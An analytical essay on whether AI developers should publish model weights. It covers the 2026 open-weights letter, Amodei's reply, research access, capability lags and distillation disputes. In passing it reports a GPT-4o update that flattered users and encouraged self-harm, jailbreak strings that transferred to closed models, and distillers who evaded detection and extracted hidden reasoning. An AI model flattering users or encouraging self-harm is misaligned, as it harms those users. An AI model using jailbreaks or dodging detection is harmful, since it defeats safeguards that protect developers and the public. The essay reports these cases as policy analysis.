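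The balance of these effects depends partly on whose interests count. Faster progress is valuable if the people alive now matter most, because many of them will otherwise die before advanced AI can help them. If future generations matter equally, reducing the risk of a permanent catastrophe is more important than speed, and on that view Bostrom leans against openness about science and code in the final stages of the race.

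Bostrom therefore considers being open early and closed later, much as Ilya Sutskever had proposed inside OpenAI. Knowledge published early will probably have spread by the final stage, so publishing it does little to make the race closer. But a developer that can close whenever it likes has not made a credible promise to share the benefits, which was one of the main reasons for being open. Bostrom doesn't resolve this conflict. He does favour sharing safety techniques at every stage, as long as this doesn't reveal too much else.

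The leading companies have since stopped publishing many of their methods, and the race is still close, so openness cannot be the only reason developers find it hard to pause. People inside the companies now worry about this difficulty. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a statement of 28 July 2026 in which 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. If such an effort depended on every developer agreeing to slow down, openness could make it harder, because more developers would be capable enough that their agreement was needed.

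### Connor Leahy's change of view

Connor Leahy has argued on both sides of this question. In 2019 he dropped his plan to publish a copy of GPT-2, reportedly because people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, persuaded him that publishing it would set a bad precedent. He still went on to help found EleutherAI, then left it for Conjecture, which EleutherAI describes as an alignment research organisation, meaning one that works on the control problem.

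Leahy denies that he ever wanted to release everything. In an interview about EleutherAI, he said its official position had always been that "not everything should be released". He said the group had discovered "at least two capabilities advancements ahead of anyone else in the world" and kept them secret. Responding later to critics of Conjecture, he wrote that models of the size and strength EleutherAI released should be public "in some specific situations for some specific reasons". He said EleutherAI had not released anything that would push the frontier.

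By then he was also trying to stop other developers from building more capable systems. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That November he attended the first international AI Safety Summit and campaigned for a pause with ControlAI, a non-profit that works to prevent human extinction from AI. He warned that if people build systems more capable than humans and do not control them, "then the future belongs to them, not us". In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was becoming ControlAI's US director.

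These statements suggest that Leahy dropped the premise that nobody can stop others from building models stronger than GPT-3, but did not change his mind about whether models of GPT-3's size were safe to release. In 2021 EleutherAI treated the spread of large models as inevitable and asked what good it could do given that. Leahy now asks governments to prevent the most dangerous models from being built. This goes further than withholding weights, because a system that escapes its developer's control is dangerous even if the developer never publishes it.

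Some critics of Conjecture suggest that Leahy favoured openness when it brought him rewards at EleutherAI and secrecy when he worked with more cautious people. His incentives did change, but EleutherAI had already said in 2021 that it would not release a model of unprecedented size, so he did not invent that limit after leaving.

### The open letter of July 2026

EleutherAI and its former leader were on different sides in the summer of 2026, when the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese open-weight models. One of those models, Kimi K3, had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. On 24 July, technology companies and other groups responded with an open letter against restrictions, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted in his first post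 on X (Fortune, 2026).

Nvidia's version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that the three biggest absentees, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, sold closed models and would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed that weekend. Willison reported 235 signatories on 2 August. A day later, Microsoft's version (2026) listed more than 270, including Amazon and EleutherAI but still not Anthropic.

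Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let small firms, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices for every task. They also expect more competition, and want customers to be able to keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

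The signatories accept the first premise of the case for withholding, that released weights are beyond the developer's control and modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they think a ban is the wrong response, because attackers will use advanced AI anyway and defenders need models of similar strength to detect and simulate their attacks. Open models also let many independent teams look for weaknesses and develop safeguards.

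They add that closed models are not safe by default. Intruders can breach them, customters can misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If a few closed models come to support much of the economy, each becomes a single point of failure. This is a fair objection to treating secrecy as sufficient protection, but it does not show that publishing the weights is safer, because publication gives everyone the access that a thief might gain to a closed model.

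### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei responded for Anthropic on Monday 27 July. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control. He also rejected banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, because the people likely to carry out an attack "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Axios reports that White House adviser David Sacks was among those who had accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its sales. Amodei admitted that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but denied that this had ever been his aim.

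His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. Publication makes no difference to this danger, since a government might train the worst such model in secret for its own army and security services. He wants to address the danger mainly by restricting chips and large-scale distillation.

His second fear is that models will be misused in cyber or biological attacks, or will not reliably follow their developers' intentions. Like those who argue for withholding weights, he reasons that open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones because developers can hardly apply safeguards to them or monitor their use, and cannot withdraw them. He therefore wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He welcomes industry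 proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

Amodei disputes the signatories' claim that wide access favours defence, and thinks it could just as easily favour attack. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines.

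The signatories' main example is defence against cyberattacks, where a defender with a good model can find a flaw and fix it, while Amodei's is biology, where finding a weakness does not produce a vaccine. Both could be right about their own example. But developers release one set of weights for all purposes, so a benefit in cybersecurity would have to outweigh any harm in biology, and the signatories do not try to show that it would.

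They also disagree about when to act. The signatories favour protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which would prevent officials from restricting useful models because of speculation. Amodei wants evidence before release. He has the better argument where the possible harm is very large, because a developer cannot recall an open model after it has caused harm. For smaller harms, the signatories' approach is more reasonable, since society can learn from mistakes and recover.

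Amodei expects too much of testing, however, when he says it should settle whether attackers or defenders gain more. A test can show whether a model helps someone design a pathogen, but not how quickly a country could produce and distribute a vaccine. He also concedes that testing would have to be global to work, and that even the Chinese government would need to take part. He thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons. Until there is such an agreement, American rules could restrain American developers while Moonshot and others continued to publish, which would strengthen the signatories' warning about driving innovation overseas.

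He also stops short of saying that nobody should publish weights above some level of capability. He does not settle whether open models are more dangerous or whether developers can reduce the danger, and he does not say what should happen when an open-weight model fails a test. A closed developer could add filters, restrict access and try again, but if users can remove whatever an open developer adds, withholding the weights may be the only effective remedy.

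## Does independent research need open models?

Withholding a capable model's weights does more harm if independent researchers could have learned a lot from them. EleutherAI claimed in 2021 that researchers can't do some kinds of safety work without the weights. Some research questions do require them, but others don't, and a few require much more than the weights.

### What each kind of question requires

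One correct answer from a closed model is enough to show that at least one AI system can solve a certain problem. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) accept closed models for this purpose and for producing solutions that people can check, such as mathematical proofs. They also think that researchers who study how AI affects the public should generally test the products the public uses. One of the ten authors works at EleutherAI.

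Michaelov and colleagues are much stricter about research meant to show how a model works or how it will behave next time. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, but a closed service mostly returns only text. In one of their examples, Marissa forgets her pillow on a camping trip and instead fills an old sweater with something, which could sensibly be leaves but not water. Neither word may be the model's first choice, so a researcher has to compare their probabilities to find out whether the model can tell them apart. Asking the model directly is a different test, and in studies of grammar it has favoured larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. The original GPT-3 let users look up the probability of a word they had chosen, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no current closed model that does.

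| Question | Access it requires |
|---|---|
| Can any current system do this task? | Prompts and answers |
| How likely is the model to produce a particular word? | Output probabilities |
| Which parts of the model produce an answer? | Internal activations |
| Does further training remove a safeguard? | Fine-tuning, ideally with full control of the method |
| When did an ability appear? | Checkpoints |
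| Did a particular kind of text cause a behaviour? | Training data, checkpoints and training code |

Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, examined what researchers have done with published weights. From the most-cited papers that named one of eight open model families, they identified 258 that needed the weights. Researchers fine-tuned a model in 67% of these papers, examined its internals in 27%, and compressed it to run on less hardware in 27%, with some overlap. In 137 papers that used closed models, researchers almost always only sent prompts and read the answers. Some companies sell fine-tuning of closed models, but Miller and colleagues had to search separately for papers that used it, and found eight.

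These figures don't show what share of research needs the weights, because Miller and colleagues searched for papers that did. Much of the work also had little to do with safety, such as fine-tuning open models to make them better at chemistry. But the sample includes safety research that nobody could have done through an ordinary interface. In one study, researchers found that even a minor edit to a specific layer of a model could lead to unaligned answers on subjects such as biotechnology and finance.

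None of the eight model families, which include Llama and Mistral, had public pretraining data. Researchers could examine the models' internals but could not find out what text the models had been trained on.

### Pythia

EleutherAI built Pythia to study how training shapes a model. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released it in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate passages. Each of the sixteen training runs used about 300 billion tokens, in steps of about 2.1 million.

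The team saved one checkpoint before training began, ten more during the first 512 steps, and then one every 1,000 steps, for a total of 154 per model. By their count, some models in Meta's OPT family had only two public checkpoints, and some of EleutherAI's own GPT-Neo models had 30. They also published a tool that reconstructs the exact batch of text a model was trained on at any step.

The team gave all the models their training text in the same order and kept the design as consistent as possible across sizes, even where they expected this to hurt the smaller models. A researcher who finds a difference between the 1-billion-parameter and 12-billion-parameter models can therefore attribute it to size with some confidence.

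The full record also let the team rerun part of the training with one change. They retrained four of the models from a point 21 billion tokens (7%) before the end, using the same text in the same order but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. On WinoBias, which tests whether a model links occupations to stereotyped pronouns, the retrained models gave fewer stereotyped answers, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. Scores on a general language test barely fell. Comparing models trained on two different datasets would not have separated the effect of the pronouns from the effects of other differences. The evidence about bias is less solid than the method, because WinoBias was not designed for this type of model and a second bias test gave noisy results.

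To study how abilities form, Biderman and colleagues also tested models on arithmetic and trivia at several checkpoints. For each checkpoint, they counted how often the relevant numbers and names had appeared in the training text up to that point. After about 65,000 steps, or 45% of training, models with at least 2.8 billion weights began to do better on questions whose terms had appeared more often. Smaller models largely lacked this pattern.

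### Memorisation, from 2023 to 2026

A language model sometimes repeats long passages of its training text word for word, which is a problem if the text includes someone's medical record. Several of Pythia's creators expected a model to memorise more of what it had read recently. To check, they prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. If order makes no difference, the number of memorised sequences $K$ in a batch should follow a Poisson distribution whose average, $\lambda$, stays constant throughout training:

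$$P(K=k)=\frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

The data fitted this distribution extremely well, so a developer can't protect sensitive text by placing it at the start or end of training. The team still suggested placing it at the start, so that the developer could test an early checkpoint and stop training if the model had memorised the text.

In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested this idea and found that the warning comes too late. After about 16% of training, the 12-billion-parameter model had memorised only half of the sequences from the start of training that it would have memorised by the end. The share passed 90% only when training was about 86% complete, by which time a developer has spent most of the training budget.

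A later study of the same models, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), had more encouraging results. It also tracked memorisation token by token, without requiring the model to get all 32 tokens right. It found that a large part of memorisation happens before step 20,000 of 143,000, while the model is still learning basic English or even earlier. It reports that this makes memorisation predictable much earlier in training.

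This work required more than the final weights. Researchers need the training text to tell whether a passage is a copy, and checkpoints to tell when the model learned it. The 2026 study of brain activity that used OLMo 2 needed checkpoints for a similar reason. Researchers who test whether filtering the training data makes a model safer need control of the data.

### When a closed model changes or disappears

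Companies retire old models, and outside researchers can then no longer repeat studies that used them. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, counted the models named in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. Commercial closed models made up 77.7% of the 8,931 mentions. In 42% of all mentions, the company had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 in October 2025, 16 months after releasing it, and a third of the 172 papers that named it came out after its retirement. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4, the most-cited model in the sample, on 23 October 2026.

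The problem is probably somewhat worse than these figures show. Wolfrath and colleagues left out abstracts that named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", because readers can't tell which model the researchers used. They also extracted the model names with GPT-4o, a closed model, so their own study may eventually be hard to repeat.

A company can also change a model without changing its name. Michaelov and colleagues cite a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which scores at recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Companies can also alter hidden instructions, filters and web search without changing the model itself, and outsiders can't tell which one caused a change in the output.

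In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found, without access to the weights, that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then went back to an earlier version, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) recount in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. OpenAI could correct the fault for everyone because it had not published the weights. But once the faulty version was gone, outsiders could not investigate what had caused its behaviour.

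Hosted models can disappear quickly. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that, of fifteen hosted models whose testing finished on 11 June 2026, ten were gone by 17 August. If a model's weights are public, a researcher can save a copy before the host withdraws it.

Closed models are only one reason that outsiders can't repeat studies. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, examined 85 papers from two 2024 conferences, 69 of which used OpenAI models. Of those 69, only 18 appeared to provide all their code and data, and just five provided enough to run. The team could not fully reproduce any of the five, though two seemed partly reproducible. Most of the 69 studies therefore could not be repeated even before OpenAI's models became an obstacle, because the researchers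 had published their own work only in part. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends that studies of proprietary models also test at least one open model for comparison, which would let others repeat part of the work.

Companies can also end a study by closing the researcher's account. A researcher who tries to bypass a model's safeguards looks much like an attacker, and Biderman told the US Senate forum in 2023 that companies sometimes suspend researchers for testing the limits.

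Many scientists have moved to models they can download. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles for research that used language models. Among papers that used a single model family, the share using GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026, when the share using open-weight models reached 44.0%. Among papers that used several families, 87.2% included an open-weight one. Dunivin warns against treating this as a turn to open science. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for half of the open-weight choices in single-family papers, and researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight model. Cost, language and availability may explain more of the shift than any commitment to openness. The figures cover all of science and do not separate out safety research.

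### Structured access

Toby Shevlane, who interviewed AI researchers about the release of models such as GPT-2, is the best-known advocate of structured access. He argued that developers should consider letting people use a model through a service that permits safe uses and blocks dangerous ones, rather than only choosing whether to publish it or keep it secret. On this view, researchers need a better service more than they need the weights.

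Judging by Michaelov and colleagues' complaints, that service would let researchers choose an exact version of the language model, with a promise to keep it available for a reasonable period. It would also let them run the model without the filters and hidden instructions around it, and it would return full probabilities. A company could do all this without publishing the weights, but Michaelov and colleagues know of none that offers the necessary guarantees about versions. Miller and colleagues point to the commercial reason. An interface that reveals more is more useful to researchers, but it also exposes more of the company's intellectual property.

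Researchers can already examine a model's internals remotely. The American National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs large open-weight models on shared computers, and researchers use a tool called NNsight to read or change a model's internal activations while it runs. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes the system, and Europe has a counterpart called eDIF. So far these services have mainly helped people who lack the hardware to run open-weight models themselves. A company could offer the same kind of tool for a closed model if it were confident that users could not infer its secrets from the results.

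| Arrangement | What outsiders can do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid interface | Send prompts; sometimes fine-tune in a limited way | The company, through its terms of use |
| Researcher access programme | Whatever the company grants, often the same interface at lower cost | The company, which selects applicants |
| Outside evaluators working with a company | Potentially anything, including tests of unreleased versions | The company, by agreement with the evaluator |
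| Remote tools such as NDIF | Read and change internal activations | The service's operators, for models with public weights |
| Downloaded weights | Anything that does not need withheld data or checkpoints | The researcher, within the licence |

An evaluator inside a company could see far more than someone who downloads an open-weight model, because the company could show them training data, checkpoints and versions it never releases. Such access works well for auditing a particular model before launch, but much less well for open-ended research, because few people can take part and others usually can't repeat the work.

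A company that controls access can also end it at any time, as the academics who built Baldur with Google found. An independent body that selected researchers and protected their right to publish could prevent much of this. With such a body and remote tools, structured access could probably replace public weights for most tests of behaviour and much interpretability research. It would also let researchers study models too dangerous to publish. They still could not answer questions about training unless the company also opened its data and checkpoints.

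### From small models to frontier models

Pythia is weak enough that releasing it poses little danger, but people who worry about frontier models need to know whether findings about Pythia also hold for those models. Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many weights as the largest Pythia model. Pythia's models are also base models from 2023, so researchers can't use them to study how later methods, such as long reasoning before an answer, affect behaviour.

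The memorisation study provides a direct measurement, though only within the Pythia family. Biderman and colleagues used each smaller model to predict which sequences the 12-billion model would memorise:

| Smaller model | Share of its memorised sequences that the 12-billion model also memorised | Share of the 12-billion model's memorised sequences that it identified |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 95.6% | 19.7% |
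| 1.4 billion | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 6.9 billion | 88.4% | 79.5% |

If a small model has memorised a passage, a larger one trained on the same text very probably has too. But the smallest model had memorised only a fifth of what the largest had, and even a model more than half the largest one's size had memorised only four-fifths. A developer could therefore use a small model to find a problem, but not to rule one out. Someone who had studied only the smaller models would also have mostly missed the link between term frequency and accuracy.

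Interpretability researchers have tended to study models smaller than the largest ones with public weights. *NNsight and NDIF* examined 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models and found that the size gap between the models studied and newly released open-weight models widened between 2019 and 2024. Limited access to hardware was probably one reason, and shared services can help with that.

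Other results have carried over well. Character strings that researchers had developed to defeat open models' safeguards also worked against closed models such as GPT-4. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from much smaller models. *Position* (2025), which proposes requiring frontier laboratories to release small "analog" models, counts more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used versions of LLaMA to develop attacks, defences or interpretability tools. It says several of these tools later transferred to proprietary frontier models.

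Part of the disagreement comes from confusing methods with findings. Engineers can test an interpretability tool developed on a small model by applying it to a large one. A finding about what a small model has learned, or can't do, is much harder to extend, because the large model may have learned more. The best evidence that results transfer from small models to large ones mostly concerns methods and overall loss, while the memorisation results show that small models can be poor predictors of a large model's specific behaviour.

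Researchers can get closer to the frontier by using the strongest open-weight models. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), these tend to trail the best proprietary models by only several months. Casper and colleagues report that the release of DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier. This is the best current support for EleutherAI's claim about weights, because outsiders could examine and alter a model nearly as capable as the ones they worried about.

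The strongest open-weight models, however, come without their training data. Pythia and Olmo 3 come with theirs but are much smaller, so researchers must choose between a model close to the frontier and one they can study completely. Casper and colleagues think the research on training data most directly relevant to risk would test how realistic changes to the data affect frontier models. Only a frontier developer, or an outsider it gives access to, can currently run that experiment. The small models proposed in *Position* would help outsiders develop methods if laboratories built them in the same way as their largest systems, but the small models would be a poor basis for declaring the larger systems safe.

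## Does withholding stop capabilities from spreading?

Companies that withhold a model make outside research harder, often on the grounds that secrecy keeps dangerous capabilities from spreading. EleutherAI doubted this in 2021, saying that the only secret about GPT-3 was that such a model was possible. Many critics of secrecy likewise believe that once one laboratory shows something can be done, others will work out the details. Developers have published a great deal about some models and very little about others, so there is now some evidence on how much those details matter.

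### The wait for another GPT-3

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Cottier, 2022), a study for the research group Rethink Priorities, traced the origins of GPT-3 and eight similar models. According to EleutherAI, OpenAI had expected to stay ahead of replications by about six months at best. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. The first openly released model as good as GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after the paper.

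Cottier also estimated how much time followers lost because of what OpenAI withheld. He looked at project timelines, asked people who had trained large models, and gave a best guess and a range he thought had a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

| Material | Project | Estimated effect | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code, withheld | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months lost | 1 to 6 months |
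| Training code, withheld | OPT-175B | 2 weeks lost | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Large datasets and the code to process them, unavailable | GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks lost | 1 to 10 weeks |
| Training settings, published | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 weeks saved | 0 to 6 weeks |

EleutherAI worked on its training software for more than a year, so Cottier thought GPT-3's code would have saved the group at least a month, even though it would still have had to adapt the code to its own processors. Meta's training log covers only about 11 weeks, so Meta had much less time to save. Removing duplicates from the Pile had taken several days, and Cottier guessed that all the work on the data took at least ten times as long.

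Some of these figures rest on very little evidence. To estimate how much computing OpenAI saved the developers who followed it by publishing GPT-3's settings, Cottier first guessed that finding good settings takes 35% of a project's computing. One researcher told him about 10%. He gave that answer three times the weight of his own and arrived at 16%, then halved it because settings from other models would have helped anyway. His final estimate was 8%, or about $440,000, with an interval from 1% to 20%.

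Even so, the missing code and data account for only about three of the 21 months that EleutherAI needed. Cottier found in *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022) that the main obstacle was getting enough computing power. GPT-3's history therefore mostly supports EleutherAI's premise. But it is an easy test of that premise, because OpenAI had published the design and settings. A fully secret method might have delayed followers longer.

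### Who loses most from secrecy

Cottier estimates that EleutherAI lost about four times as much time as Meta did because of the missing code. Meta had more engineers, with more experience building this kind of software. A group that can't see how someone else solved a problem has to solve it again, and this takes the least skilled groups longest.

Secrecy about methods matters most for groups that have money but lack expertise, such as a government that can buy processors but has few people who know how to use them. EleutherAI had assumed that a few very capable actors would cause nearly all the harm, and a government with good engineers would presumably have lost about two weeks, as Meta did. Most criminals are less skilled than Meta and would have taken far longer, but a small criminal group could never have paid for the computing, which Cottier put at about $6 million for OPT-175B. Such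 a group needs finished weights, so hiding the code makes little difference to it.

### When the method is secret too

A harder test of the premise came in September 2024, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 and published much less about how the model worked than it had for GPT-3. Several other laboratories produced their own reasoning models within months. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that others broke soon after Roger Bannister did. When one laboratory succeeds, its rivals know that the approach works and put more people and money into it. The newsletter also cites AlphaFold 2, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months from limited public information.

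DeepSeek released R1, the best-known reply to o1, about four months after o1's preview version. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that R1 did not fully catch up on WeirdML, a separate set of machine learning tasks. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training computation, but calls the figure for o1 speculative.

Developers who know that a result is possible still have to work out how to achieve it. Epoch AI points out that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, still use much more computing on experiments than on their final training runs. They would not need so many experiments if they could infer the leaders' methods. The withheld details evidently have some value, though rivals with enough processors can make up for not having them by running more experiments.

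### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI has measured how far open-weight models lag behind the leading model overall, using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For its latest estimate, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It then found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that open model, and counted the days since. To allow for noise in the scores, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the resamples.

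| Period | Average lag | Average gap in index points (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) | 7 (0 to 14) |
| January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | 8 (7 to 11) |

The stricter test requires the open model's score to be higher than the older model's. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. K2.6 fails the stricter test, but the ranges for the two scores overlap so much that it could pass the looser one.

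The lag has also varied widely around these averages. In its earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that open models took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B briefly matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The change from 3.5 to 4 months is too small to show that the gap is widening, especially since the first analysis averaged over levels of capability and the second over days.

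Another measurement suggests that the gap is instead narrowing. According to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed frontier in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a calculation by the programmer yaroslavvb using a different index, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model 3.4 months older. All these estimates show a lag of months, but they differ on whether it is growing.

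The true lag is probably longer than four months. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones, and that closed laboratories don't always release their best models. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suspects that the Artificial Analysis index, another popular measure, also overstates how well open models perform, though he expects them to stay close in coding. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning and six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

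These figures measure how long ago the leaders were as good as the followers are now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a post by scaling01, distinguishes this from how long the followers will take to reach today's frontier. The second gap matters more to someone deciding whether to withhold a new model, but nobody can measure it in advance. If the followers are running short of computing power, it could be much longer than four months.

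The lag also doesn't measure the effect of secrecy. A follower that learned everything about a new model on launch day would still need perhaps three months for a training run, by Epoch AI's rough figure, although in practice followers start work before a rival's launch. The lag depends, too, on someone choosing to publish. In 2022 Cottier thought it 70% likely that at least one developer would stay within a year of the best results and deliberately spread its models for the next five years, and he named Meta as a candidate. The forecast has held so far, but mostly because of Chinese companies, and Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases. If those companies all stopped publishing weights, the measured lag would grow even if nobody had become better at keeping secrets.

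### Learning from a model's answers

Four months is a surprisingly short lag, given that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Distillation, which here means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, may partly explain why the lag is so short. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but most forbid competitors from distilling them.

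Besides finished answers, the stronger model can write out the steps of an argument, which the weaker model learns to imitate. It can also grade the weaker model's attempts, and the grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A company that sells access to the stronger model provides all of this to every customer, even if it publishes no paper, code or weights.

Epoch AI estimates that distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, could let a developer get several times more out of the same computing power, but probably not enough to make up for a tenfold shortage. Its evidence includes smaller Qwen models distilled from R1. R1 scored 97.3% on the MATH benchmark and 71.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A copy with 32 billion weights scored 94.3% and 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9% and 33.8%. The smallest copy kept most of R1's mathematics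 score but lost more than half of its science score, so a narrow skill seems to transfer much more easily than broad ability. Distilling R1 took about 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the text in Olmo 3's main training run.

Distilled models may do well on familiar benchmarks but worse on other tasks. Strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning as well as distillation, and a developer has to build and pay for that training itself.

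### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the developers got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the suspicious requests with ordinary ones. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

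Some of the alleged prompts show why hiding a model's reasoning gives only partial protection. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This written reasoning can be useful for training even if it differs from how the model first reached the answer.

The dispute grew after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. He alleged that Moonshot had built a platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection, and that it had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia processors, which could have helped it at least as much as distillation.

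Moonshot had not publicly responded to the White House's accusation when Hamit (2026) wrote *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson attributed the country's AI progress to "self-reliance" but did not address the details of the accusation (Gokce, *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'*, 2026). However, Shepard and Eastland report in Business Standard that China has rejected claims that its developers used distillation unfairly and has threatened reprisals for any American penalties. They add that Anthropic and OpenAI have also accused Alibaba.

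Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that outside researchers objected that the government had shown no evidence for its claim about K3, and that some pointed to the model's own technical innovations. Others doubted the claim because K3 appeared so soon after Fable. However, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that Moonshot AI's model identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. That fits distillation, but a model might also pick up the habit from the many Claude conversations posted online.

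Anthropic's February account is more convincing because it gives numbers and explains how the company identified each lab, partly by matching account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and outsiders can't inspect the underlying records. Even a complete record of the exchanges would not show how much they improved the Chinese models. There is therefore much better evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's answers than that those answers account for K3's strength.

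A company could prevent most distillation by keeping its best model for itself or for a few trusted customers. But it would lose much of the income that funds the next model, so a company that depends on selling access will probably continue to leak some capability.

### Whether openness speeds up the leaders

Leading companies also read papers and download models. DeepSeek published MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while running, and GRPO, a cheaper form of reinforcement learning, and any frontier company could adopt them. Some ideas help rich companies most. Epoch AI gives the example of the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with the amount of computing used. A small laboratory that publishes such an idea may widen the gap with leading companies that it hoped to close. The leaders also publish less than they used to, so they benefit more from open publication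 than they contribute to it.

The effect of a release depends heavily on its timing. In 2022 Cottier was 90% confident that training code released long after the original model, such as EleutherAI's, would speed up the top developers' next large models by no more than a month, because those developers already had their own code. He expected the open release of OPT-175B and BLOOM to advance performance on practical tasks by about half a month and to have no significant effect on more basic abilities. Publishing the code for a new record-setting model would have a much larger effect.

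By these estimates, EleutherAI's early releases seem to have sped up progress very little, and the GPT-3 paper much more. But the estimates depend on open models arriving about two years late. Open-weight models now arrive within months and sometimes contain new methods, so a leading company has more to learn from them.

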